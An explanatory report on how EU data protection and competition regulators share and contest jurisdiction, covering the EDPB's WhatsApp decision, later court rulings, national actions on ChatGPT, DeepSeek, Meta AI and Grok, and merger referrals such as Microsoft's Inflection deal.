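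WhatsApp filed its comments with the Irish authority on 28 May, a few days before the referral, and did not argue its case before the Board. The lead authority collects a company's comments and forwards them to the Board, which checks that the company has had the chance to respond to the material the Board will use.

### What the Board changed

The Board ruled on each objection separately. It sided with the objectors on most of the important points.

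| Point in dispute | The Irish draft | The Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Information about WhatsApp's "legitimate interests" in using data | No infringement | Infringement |
| Non-users' phone numbers after WhatsApp had turned them into codes | Anonymous data | Personal data, when stored with the numbers of the users who had them as contacts |
| The GDPR's general principle of transparency | No finding | Infringement |
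| Information about whether people must provide their data | A recommendation to improve it | Infringement |
| Time allowed for WhatsApp to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Infringements that count towards the fine | Only the gravest | All of them |
| Turnover of the whole corporate group | Relevant to the maximum fine | Relevant to the amount as well |
| Size of the fine | €30 million to €50 million | Higher, with the amount left to the Irish authority |

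The dispute about coded phone numbers was partly technical. WhatsApp used lossy hashing, which turns a number into a code and discards some of the information. The Irish authority thought this made the data anonymous, which would have put it outside the GDPR. Six authorities objected, and the Board concluded that the table of codes, combined with the users' phone numbers, was still personal data. WhatsApp had therefore also failed to inform non-users about the coded data. The Board relied on the written file and did not test WhatsApp's software itself.

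The Board did not uphold every objection. Hungary and Italy argued that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally, but the Board found no objective evidence of intent and left the finding of negligence in place. It rejected two German objections about the limited scope of the inquiry because they did not meet the definition in Article 4(24). Two other objections met the definition, one from Germany on whether WhatsApp had a legal basis for using non-users' data and one from Hungary on whether it collected too much data. The Board couldn't uphold them because the Irish file contained too little evidence to show an infringement.

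The Board's decision was binding on the Irish authority, which then issued its own binding decision to WhatsApp. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the Irish authority reassessed the fine using the factors the Board had listed and set it at €225 million. It also issued a reprimand and ordered WhatsApp to bring its practices into line with the law. The fine was four and a half times the top of the range first proposed, and came to about 50 cents per person affected, based on the German authority's count.

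Most of these disagreements were about what a rule meant or which remedy to choose, and regulators can settle both by vote. A vote is less useful when facts are missing. The Board worked from a file the lead authority had compiled, so an issue the lead authority had not investigated could drop out of the case even if other regulators thought it serious.

### Whether the Board can order a new investigation

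In December 2022 the Board tried to close that gap. While deciding disputes over three more Irish drafts, about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, it told the Irish authority to conduct new investigations and issue new drafts on the results. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the disputed question was whether the services processed sensitive data. The Irish authority accepted the Board's findings on the existing drafts but asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the instructions to investigate, arguing that the Board had no general power to supervise independent national authorities.

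The General Court of the European Union dismissed all three actions in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* on 29 January 2025. The judges reasoned that an objection can concern something a draft leaves out. If the lead authority has not examined a practice, nobody can tell whether it broke the law, and Article 65 requires the Board to rule on every matter that a relevant and reasoned objection raises. The judges treated the scope of an investigation as part of the substance of a case, not as a procedural matter for the lead authority alone.

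The Irish authority also relied on its independence, which the EU treaties protect. The court answered that an independent authority can still be scrutinized by other regulators, as long as they are independent too, as the Board's members are. The court also addressed the objection that reopened inquiries would burden companies and delay decisions. It said a lead authority can avoid this by investigating fully from the start. The authority can also issue a final decision on the points already examined while it investigates the others, as the Irish authority had done.

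Under the judgment, the Board can tell a lead authority such as Ireland's what to investigate, but the lead authority still decides how to conduct the investigation and, normally, when. The Board can force it to put the new inquiry ahead of its other work only through the GDPR's separate urgency procedure, which also lets national authorities take temporary measures of their own.

The second protection matters in practice because a reluctant lead authority can comply slowly when a majority of regulators obliges it to open an inquiry. In *European Court decision today repudiates Irish Data Protection Commission posture* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, accuses the Irish authority of making the order necessary by refusing to investigate a key element of a complaint against Meta, the owner of all three services.

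The authority could have appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. It told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that it was reviewing the judgment (*Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*). It seems not to have appealed. *Clarity in action*, the European Data Protection Board's annual report for 2025, lists the three cases as closed and mentions no appeal, although it notes the appeals in two other cases.

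### Whether companies can challenge the Board

WhatsApp had meanwhile sued the Board over the 2021 decision. In December 2022, the General Court refused to hear the case because it regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step. It told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision in an Irish court.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), a press release on the judgment, gives two reasons. The decision was the Board's final position and bound all the authorities involved. It also changed WhatsApp's legal position directly, because the Irish authority had no discretion to reach a different result on the infringements. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the Board was right, including on whether WhatsApp had infringed the GDPR. The General Court appears not to have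 ruled on those questions by early December 2026.

The ruling corrected an odd arrangement in which WhatsApp could contest the Board's decisive findings only by suing the Irish authority, which had disagreed with many of them. An Irish judge can't annul the act of an EU body and would have had to refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice.

The drawback is more litigation. Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026) expects companies to challenge the Board in the EU courts and the national decision at home. National courts should then either wait for the EU courts or refer the question to the Court of Justice, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. WhatsApp's Irish case was already waiting, having been adjourned before the ruling, according to McCann FitzGerald's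 *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission*. The fine that the Board's vote helped to set in 2021 was therefore still in dispute five years later.

Other cases can now go ahead, including Meta's challenge to the decision behind its record €1.2 billion fine for transferring data outside the EU (Newman, 2026, *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*). DAC Beachcroft thinks companies may also try to challenge the Board's non-binding opinions, which include its 2024 opinion on AI models. Meta has already challenged an opinion on services that make users either pay or consent to advertising. The General Court rejected the case in April 2025, and Meta appealed.

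Litigation is a heavy load for an organisation as small as the Board. It was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025, when its secretariat had 47 staff and its budget was €8.8 million. The head of the secretariat said in the annual report that staffing no longer matched the workload.

### How often regulators need the vote

Most cross-border cases never reach the Board. In 2025, national authorities registered 414 new cases and issued 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop, the GDPR's name for the system of lead authorities. The Board adopted no binding decisions. It also adopted none in 2024, when authorities registered 350 cases, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

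In its annual report, the Board attributes the absence of disputes to "progress in building consensus and cooperation" among the authorities. On this reading, regulators now talk early enough to settle their differences without a vote. The figures are compatible with this explanation. New cases rose by 18 percent from 2024 to 2025, and the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose by about a third, from 982 to 1,299, without producing a binding decision. The Irish authority also fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over data transfers, more than double the WhatsApp fine, without needing a ruling from the Board.

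There are other explanations, though, and the Board has an interest in the flattering one.

The overall rate of disputes is a poor guide to how often regulators would disagree about a frontier model, partly because it combines very different cases. Many of the 572 final decisions presumably concerned individual complaints about access to data or its deletion, where regulators have little to argue about. Serious disputes have involved a much smaller group of companies. The annual report lists court challenges to seven of the Board's dispute decisions from 2021 to 2023. Six concerned services owned by Meta and the seventh concerned TikTok, and Ireland's regulator was the lead authority in all of them. The developer of a frontier model would be more like Meta than like the typical company in the 572 decisions.

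Another explanation is that the Board's earlier decisions had already settled some of the most contested law. After 2021, a lead authority knew that it had to count every infringement in a fine and consider the turnover of the whole group. The Board says each decision leaves it free to judge later cases differently, but a lead authority that expects to lose a vote still has good reason to write a draft the others will accept. This explanation partly agrees with the Board's own, since regulators do reach agreement early. But they do so with the votes of 2021 to 2023 in mind, and dialogue alone might not have had the same result.

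Delay may also keep disagreements out of the statistics on disputes, because a disagreement can't reach the Board until the lead authority has produced a draft and the others have objected to it. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook had not given him access to his data in an internal database called Hive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails*. The Irish authority produced a draft decision only in October 2025. Meta challenged the draft in the Irish High Court, which rejected its arguments on 21 May 2026. The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026) puts the possible fine at up to €430 million.

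The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how many objections authorities raised each year, how many they withdrew, and how often the lead authority changed its draft in response, but the annual report's figures on cooperation and disputes don't include these numbers. The TikTok fine is good evidence that regulators can agree on a large and politically sensitive case, though the Hive complaint is equally good evidence that some of the hardest cases had not yet reached the stage where regulators can formally disagree. All the explanations are probably partly true, and two years is a short period from which to infer a lasting change.

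### The Belgian broadcaster case

The quiet period ended on 28 May 2026, when the Board ruled on a complaint about cookie banners on the website of VRT, a Belgian public broadcaster (European Data Protection Board, *EDPB requires Belgian DPA to handle the merits of NOYB cookie banner*, 2026). Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had filed the complaint in Austria on behalf of an individual. The Belgian authority took the lead because VRT is in Belgium. It proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain, without deciding whether the banners were lawful.

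The Austrian authority objected that the Belgian one should have ruled on the substance. The Board agreed, finding that nobody had shown the elements needed to prove an abuse. It instructed the Belgian authority to assess the complaint on its merits and send the other authorities a new draft.

The case was small compared with WhatsApp's, with one objecting authority and a website aimed mainly at one country. It shows that a dispute this small can reach the Board and that a company's size does not determine whether regulators disagree. The two authorities disagreed about whether to examine VRT's conduct at all, and had not yet considered whether it broke the law.

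The Board's answer has the same weakness as its orders to the Irish authority in 2022. The Belgian authority must now do the work it tried to avoid, and the others may object again to the new draft. Article 65 settled the dispute between the authorities but left the complainant without a decision on the cookie banners.

### Delay and the 2025 procedural regulation

The most common complaint about the one-stop-shop is that it takes too long. Noyb filed a complaint about Meta's data processing on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and the dispute was still running in 2025, according to the group's chairman, Max Schrems, cited by PPC Land. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes investigations that often last for years to differences between national procedures.

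The Board's vote caused little of the delay in the WhatsApp case. About 31 months passed between the start of the inquiry and the Board's decision. The Irish authority spent more than 24 of them producing its draft, and objections, replies and attempts at compromise took another five. The Board decided less than two months after the referral.

The EU has responded with Regulation 2025/2518, which the Parliament and the member states adopted in November 2025. It adds procedural rules to the GDPR but leaves the majorities in Article 65 as they are. Its main changes concern the period before a dispute reaches the Board:

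- Authorities have 15 months to complete an investigation and can extend this by up to 12 months.
- A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months.
- The lead authority must send the others a summary of the key issues early in the case, as Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR Enforcement* explains.
- Common rules govern how authorities handle complaints and conduct investigations, including the criteria for admitting a cross-border complaint.

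The early summary may do more to prevent disputes than the deadlines. In the WhatsApp case, authorities that thought the inquiry was too narrow formally objected to its scope only after the Irish authority had spent two years on it. A regulator that sees the intended scope in the first few months can ask for a broader inquiry while the scope is still easy to change. The lead authority could still refuse, but the regulators would know about the disagreement sooner. Common criteria for complaints might also prevent some disputes like the Belgian one, although authorities could still differ on what counts as an abuse.

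The deadlines are fairly generous. An authority has 27 months with the full extension, so the Irish authority could have taken as long as it did over its WhatsApp draft and still met the new limit. The limit would matter in cases like the Hive complaint, where the draft took about seven years.

The new rules cover only cases opened or complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so they will not speed up the existing backlog, which will continue under the old procedures. The first 15-month deadlines will expire in July 2028, or in July 2029 for cases with a full extension.

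## ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok: data protection authorities and AI models

The one-stop-shop gives a company a lead authority only if it has a base in the EU. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so each national authority could act against it on behalf of people in its own country. Italy's authority acted four months later, and the others did not follow. That episode and later ones over Meta AI and Grok are the closest examples of national regulators differing over one AI model.

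### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) recounts. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone under an internal rule for emergencies, and his colleagues ratified it in April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

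The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it was complying, but it immediately blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, which Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists with their deadlines:

- By 30 April, OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest". The second ground lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.
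- By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on radio, television, the web and in newspapers.
- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for verifying ages. By 30 September the system had to keep out children under 13, and teenagers whose parents had not consented.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April while the Garante's inquiry continued. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is sceptical about most of what regulators did in these years, but credits the order with real changes. Within weeks, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

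Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened investigations, but none restricted the service. For about a month, ChatGPT was therefore unavailable in Italy but available in France, although the same EU law applied in both countries. The authorities did not have to agree, because each was deciding only for its own territory, and OpenAI could deal with Italy separately.

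### The taskforce and the Italian fine

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023. It was meant to coordinate investigations, exchange information and develop a common approach, according to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. It could not make decisions for its members. It published its findings 13 months later in the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (EDPB, 2024). Cross-Border Data Forum notes that these were only "preliminary views" on ongoing investigations.

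By then OpenAI had a lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's base in the EU on 15 February 2024. Other authorities sent their files to the DPC. The Garante had notified OpenAI of its formal allegations three weeks before the recognition, and it passed on only the infringements it considered to be continuing. It kept those it considered finished before 15 February.

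On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal ground, had not informed people properly and had no adequate age checks. OpenAI had also failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante and had not run the campaign ordered that spring.

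OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision on 18 March on the first ground alone, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge relied on a 2019 Board opinion about companies that set up in the EU during an investigation. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed it over in February.

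The judge also rejected the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing infringements. She reasoned that an authority has to know whether it is competent before it examines a case, but often can't tell whether an infringement has ended until afterwards. The distinction had also split one case between two authorities. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the judgment may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The court explained why Italy had lost its power but did not show that Ireland had gained power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), instead presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands".

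Christakis and Monga's argument is strongest for the unreported breach. A company has 72 hours to report a breach once it knows of it, so the deadline had probably passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. The argument is weaker for training, which OpenAI continued after it came under Irish supervision. The judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, and the two lawyers think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. According to PPC Land, the Garante could still appeal in June 2026, and it is unclear whether it did.

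Cross-Border Data Forum found in March 2026 that no European authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Its author recalls an official in another country saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that a decision there was ready and about to be published.

Ireland's regulator now drafts any new cross-border decision on OpenAI. Italy can object to the draft but can no longer fine the company by itself in cross-border cases. OpenAI brought about this change by choosing where and when to set up. ADVANT Nctm advises AI companies to treat the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management".

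### DeepSeek, a provider without an EU base

In early 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, which had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The restriction was still in force in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market because it failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

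According to Christakis and Monga, a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately, with no lead authority. Each can reach its own conclusion, and no vote can bind the others. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all these cases by getting an EU base recognised a month before the first fine.

Italy imposed much the same measure on OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI changed its product within weeks, while DeepSeek has apparently accepted losing the Italian market. An authority that can act only in its own territory can block a service there, but whether the company changes its product depends on how much it wants to return.

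### Meta's pause and the Board's opinion

Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish data protection authority was the lead authority for its AI plans from the start. In 2024, Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June, after what Cross-Border Data Forum calls intensive engagement, the Irish authority got Meta to agree, without a draft decision or a vote, to pause the plan across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

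In September, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the Board for an opinion on the law, which it said would bring Europe-wide harmonisation and clarity. Under Article 64 of the GDPR, any authority can request an opinion on a question that matters in more than one country. The Board has eight weeks to adopt the opinion by simple majority, and can extend this by six weeks. It adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

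| Question | What the Board settled | What it left to each authority |
|---|---|---|
| Is a trained model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR? | Not automatically. The chance of getting personal data from the training set out of the model must be insignificant. | Checking this for each model |
| Can a developer rely on legitimate interest? | Yes, if the interest is lawful, the developer needs the data to pursue it, and people's rights don't outweigh it. | Weighing the interests in each case, including what people could reasonably expect |
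| Does unlawful training make later use of the model unlawful? | It can, but not if the developer has made the model truly anonymous first. | Choosing the remedy, from a fine up to deletion of the training data or even the model |

The opinion does not cover the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data, such as health records. It also allows two authorities to reach opposite results on the same model, because each must weigh the competing interests for itself.

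An opinion is not binding, unlike the Board's decision on Ireland in the WhatsApp case. But if an authority doesn't follow it, any other authority concerned, or the European Commission, can bring the matter to the Board for a binding decision. The Irish authority therefore gained some protection by asking for an opinion first. As long as it followed the opinion, its peers would find it harder to say that it had misread the law, though they could still object to how it applied the law to Meta.

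### Acting alone under Article 66

A regulator that thinks the lead authority is too slow or too lenient can act without it in an emergency. Article 66 of the GDPR works in three steps:

1. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can adopt measures in its own territory at once. They can last no more than three months, and it must explain them to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the Commission.
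2. If the authority thinks that final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. Any authority can also ask for one if the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent case.
3. The Board answers within two weeks, by simple majority.

Norway used this procedure against Meta in 2023 over ads on Facebook and Instagram that Meta targeted by tracking what people did. The Irish authority had already found, after a binding decision by the Board, that Meta had no valid legal ground for targeting ads this way. In July the Norwegian authority concluded that Meta was still breaking the law and banned the practice in Norway for three months from August, with a fine of one million kroner for each day Meta did not comply.

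The ban applied only in Norway and was due to expire in November. The Norwegian authority asked the Board for an urgent binding decision. In October the Board gave the Irish authority two weeks to ban Meta from continuing the practice on its existing legal grounds anywhere in the European Economic Area.

Norway has no vote on the Board, yet it obtained a measure covering 30 countries in less than four months. Its own ban mattered mainly because it forced the Board to consider the issue. The measure applied so widely because a majority of the Board supported it. Norway had a strong case, since the Irish authority had already found an infringement and the Court of Justice had ruled against Meta on closely related points that same July.

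### Meta's restart and the German objections

Meta resumed its plans for AI training in May 2025, under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal", according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Forum reports that Meta had by then improved its notices and objection process, and had added steps to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

The data protection authority in Hamburg, which handles Meta's cases in Germany, opened an Article 66 procedure to stop Meta from training on the data of people there. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May because its preliminary assessment was that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. A few days later the Hamburg authority abandoned its procedure, saying that an urgent measure for Germany alone was not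 a suitable way to resolve differences of view across Europe.

Hamburg's position was much weaker than Norway's had been. No authority had found Meta's training unlawful, the Board's opinion allowed legitimate interest as a legal basis in principle, and a German court had just sided with Meta. If Hamburg had gone to the Board, it would have needed a majority to overrule Ireland on a balancing test that the opinion had left to each authority.

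A three-month ban is also poorly suited to training. An advertising system can stop using someone's data on the day of an order, but a developer can't easily remove data from a model that has already learned from it, which makes it more urgent to act before training starts. Even then, a temporary ban achieves little unless the Board turns it into a lasting one, because the developer can wait for it to expire and then train. Meta's training went ahead, and the Board never ruled on whether Ireland or Hamburg was right.

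### Grok from 2024 to 2026

The Irish authority was less patient with X, the social network that carries Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. No lead authority had used this power before. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). In September X made the commitment permanent and the authority closed the court case, as The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X over its Grok AI* reported.

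Noyb, the Austrian privacy group, thought this missed the main point. It had complained to nine other authorities because it believed the Irish authority had not pursued the core violations, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*. X's promise left open the large question of whether a company may train a model on public posts without asking the people who wrote them.

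In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts, including whether the training was lawful and whether X had been open about it. Unlike the 2024 agreement, an inquiry can lead to a draft decision, which the other authorities can object to. The inquiry appears not to have led to a final decision by early December 2026.

Around the turn of 2026, users found that Grok would undress people in ordinary photographs. The victims included women, celebrities and politicians, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. In February the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry, into the creation of such images and their publication on X.

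Other authorities were acting on Grok at the same time. The European Commission was investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks. In September Ireland's media regulator began investigating X's age checks and parental controls, according to The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026). That case concerns the platform, not Grok. The AI Office also gained powers over chatbots like Grok during the year.

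The GDPR's voting procedure could not have reconciled their conclusions, because it settles disputes only between data protection authorities. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

### Training on private messages

By late 2026 the Irish authority had turned to AI agents, which people can connect to their email and messaging accounts. In November it asked X to stop training models on information that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had paused this training, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites Politico.

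The Data Protection Commission reported a wider result on 4 December in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several unnamed companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read, but have now committed not to. The authority objects partly because the practice would affect people who never chose to use an agent. If someone lets an agent read their inbox, the friends who write to them probably don't know, yet their messages could end up in a training set.

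The authority also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on the GDPR's "special category" data, such as health data. Talks on this and other issues continue. The authority says it will check that companies keep their promises and take further action if necessary.

### Commitments in place of a vote

In each of the Irish cases that ended in a commitment, the company changed its plans within weeks after the authority intervened, and the change applied in 30 countries. The WhatsApp case has run for years. The difference in speed matters a great deal because a company may train a model in a few months and replace it within a year.

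When a regulator accepts a commitment from a company, it bypasses the procedure that gives other regulators a say. For example, the Polish authority might believe that training on public posts is unlawful however well a company explains it. If the Irish authority settles for better notices, there is no draft decision for the Polish authority to object to, so the Board has no dispute to vote on.

Critics also doubt whether the Irish authority should negotiate for everyone. According to PPC Land, Germany, France, Spain and Italy have all formally expressed concern about its enforcement record, and one of the commissioners appointed to lead it in 2025 had worked on public policy for Meta. Cross-Border Data Forum argues more generally that talks can improve what one company does, but only formal decisions clarify what the law requires for the rest of the market.

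The Irish authority answers that talking to companies early works best. It dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026), and says that this brought significant improvements, including in the protection of children. Most of these dealings ended in recommendations. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the process as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries and aimed at changing a product before it reaches the European market. In response to the complaint that it leaves other regulators out, the authority can point to its request for Opinion 28/2024 and its promise of 4 December to keep working with them on AI agents.

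This approach is good for speed but weaker on accountability. The figure of 180 measures how often the authority was involved, not how often a company changed something important. The authority also chooses when to consult the others. In the December statement, it declares that training on private communications breaks the GDPR. Most of its peers would probably agree, but as long as the companies comply and the authority issues no formal decision, neither the Board nor a court has anything to review.

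To press their case, the other authorities can ask the Board for an opinion, as Ireland did, or formally request help from the lead authority. If the lead authority does not respond to that request within a month, the GDPR presumes that the matter is urgent enough for Article 66. Both routes take staff and political will, and Hamburg's retreat suggests that an authority will hesitate to use them against a lead authority that has already won concessions.

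### How much of a model's risk data protection covers

The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, so it covers the personal data that a developer puts into a model and the model's output about them, true or false. The conditions that Italy's data protection authority set for ChatGPT in 2023 concerned notices, objections, legal grounds and the age of users, but not ChatGPT's capabilities. A data protection authority would have little basis for stopping a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if the developer was entitled to use all the training data.

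Even the Grok images fall only partly under this law. An altered photograph of a real child is personal data, so the Irish authority can investigate it, but a sexual image of a child who doesn't exist usually isn't personal data, although making one may well be a crime.

Data protection authorities have broad remedies but can use them only on much narrower grounds. An authority can take a service off its national market, as Italy did within days, and Opinion 28/2024 accepts that in some cases it could order a model deleted. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks could not obtain such an order from a data protection authority.

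## Microsoft and Inflection: passing a merger case up to the European Commission

The European Data Protection Board could rule on the WhatsApp case only after Ireland's regulator had spent two years preparing a draft and eight other authorities had objected to it. EU merger law settles who decides much earlier, in the first weeks of a case, before any authority has put enough work into a conclusion to want to defend it. It does this through referral, which transfers a case from national authorities to the European Commission or from the Commission to them.

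The best-known attempt to use referral against a deal between AI developers failed. In 2024 seven member states asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up. All seven withdrew their requests because the EU's highest court had ruled in another case that a state with its own merger rules can't refer a deal that those rules don't allow it to review. No authority in the EU decided whether the Inflection deal harmed competition.

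### Who reviews a merger in the EU

The Merger Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2004) divides cases between the Commission and member states according to the companies' turnover. The Commission normally reviews a merger if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. A second test covers some smaller deals between companies with substantial sales in at least three member states. Member states may not apply their own competition law to a deal that meets either test, though they can still act to protect public security, a varied media or the soundness of their banks. Each country applies its own law to other deals, so one deal may need approval in several countries.

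Once the Commission has a case, it decides alone. After an in-depth investigation, an advisory committee of national authorities gives an opinion on the draft decision. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of the opinion but can depart from it, and only the EU courts can overturn the result. National authorities therefore can't impose a majority view, unlike data protection authorities, which can do so through their Board.

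### The three main routes

Turnover is a crude guide to which authority should take a case, so the regulation allows transfers in both directions.

| Route | Who asks | Time to ask, join or object | Time for the Commission to decide on the transfer | What happens if an authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, upwards | One or more member states | 15 working days to ask, then 15 for other states to join | 10 working days after the period for joining | The Commission takes the case |
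| Article 4(5), upwards | The companies, if at least three states could review the deal | 15 working days for any of those states to object | No decision needed | The case goes to the Commission |
| Article 9, downwards | A member state with a distinct market of its own | 15 working days after the state receives a copy of the companies' notification | Normally 35 working days from notification, or 65 if the Commission has opened an in-depth investigation | After 65 days and a reminder, the case can pass to the state by default |

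Under Article 22, a state must argue that the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition on its own territory. This preliminary judgement is much easier to reach in three weeks than a view on whether to block the deal. The Commission can also invite states to make a request. It has about five weeks from the first request to accept or refuse, whereas the AI Office has four months to answer a national authority's request about a chatbot.

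Under Article 22, all national deadlines stop while states decide whether to join a referral request. Once the Commission accepts the request, the states that made or joined it can no longer apply their own merger law to the deal. A state that stays out keeps its powers, and its deadline starts running again once it says it won't join. If five countries could review a merger and three of them refer it, the companies face the Commission and two national authorities instead of five national ones, and those two can still reach a different conclusion from the Commission's.

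Article 4(5) does guarantee it, but any competent state can refuse. Suppose a deal needs approval in Austria, Spain and Sweden, and the companies would rather have the Commission review it. If Sweden objects within 15 working days, the case stays with all three countries. If none of the three objects, the Commission takes the case and no member state can review the deal. The veto makes it hard to accuse the Commission of taking cases from unwilling countries, but it also lets one authority preserve the parallel reviews that the other two wanted to avoid.

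Article 9 covers mergers that are already before the Commission but mainly affect one country. The Commission can usually choose whether to keep such a case or refer it to the national authority. However, it must refer any part that concerns a distinct market too small to count as a substantial part of the EU market. The national authority then has 45 working days to give the companies its preliminary assessment, and it may take only the measures strictly necessary to protect competition in that market.

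The Commission also faces deadlines on the merger itself. It has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if a state asks for the case or the companies offer remedies. If it has serious doubts, it gets another 90 working days, or up to 125 with remedies and agreed extensions. If it misses a deadline, the deal counts as approved. The companies normally can't complete the deal until it is approved, so they have a strong interest in finding out quickly who will review it.

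### Why seven countries asked for a review of the Inflection deal

Inflection had developed a general-purpose model and a chatbot called Pi, which offered people emotional support and advice. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it was hiring two of the company's three co-founders. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and agreed on a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection said it would switch its business to an "AI studio".

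The European Commission concluded that Microsoft, without buying Inflection, had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for AI models and chatbots. In its statement of 18 September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) republished, the Commission called this a structural change in the market that amounted to a merger. The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July the Commission therefore sent a letter inviting member states to refer the deal, and seven did.

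The Commission's statement does not name the seven, but the Dutch competition authority (ACM) explained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that the Netherlands was one of them. The Dutch were worried that Microsoft had removed an innovative new competitor, leaving consumers and businesses with fewer chatbots to choose from. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it remained to be seen whether Microsoft's stronger position would have bad effects, and that this was why an investigation was necessary.

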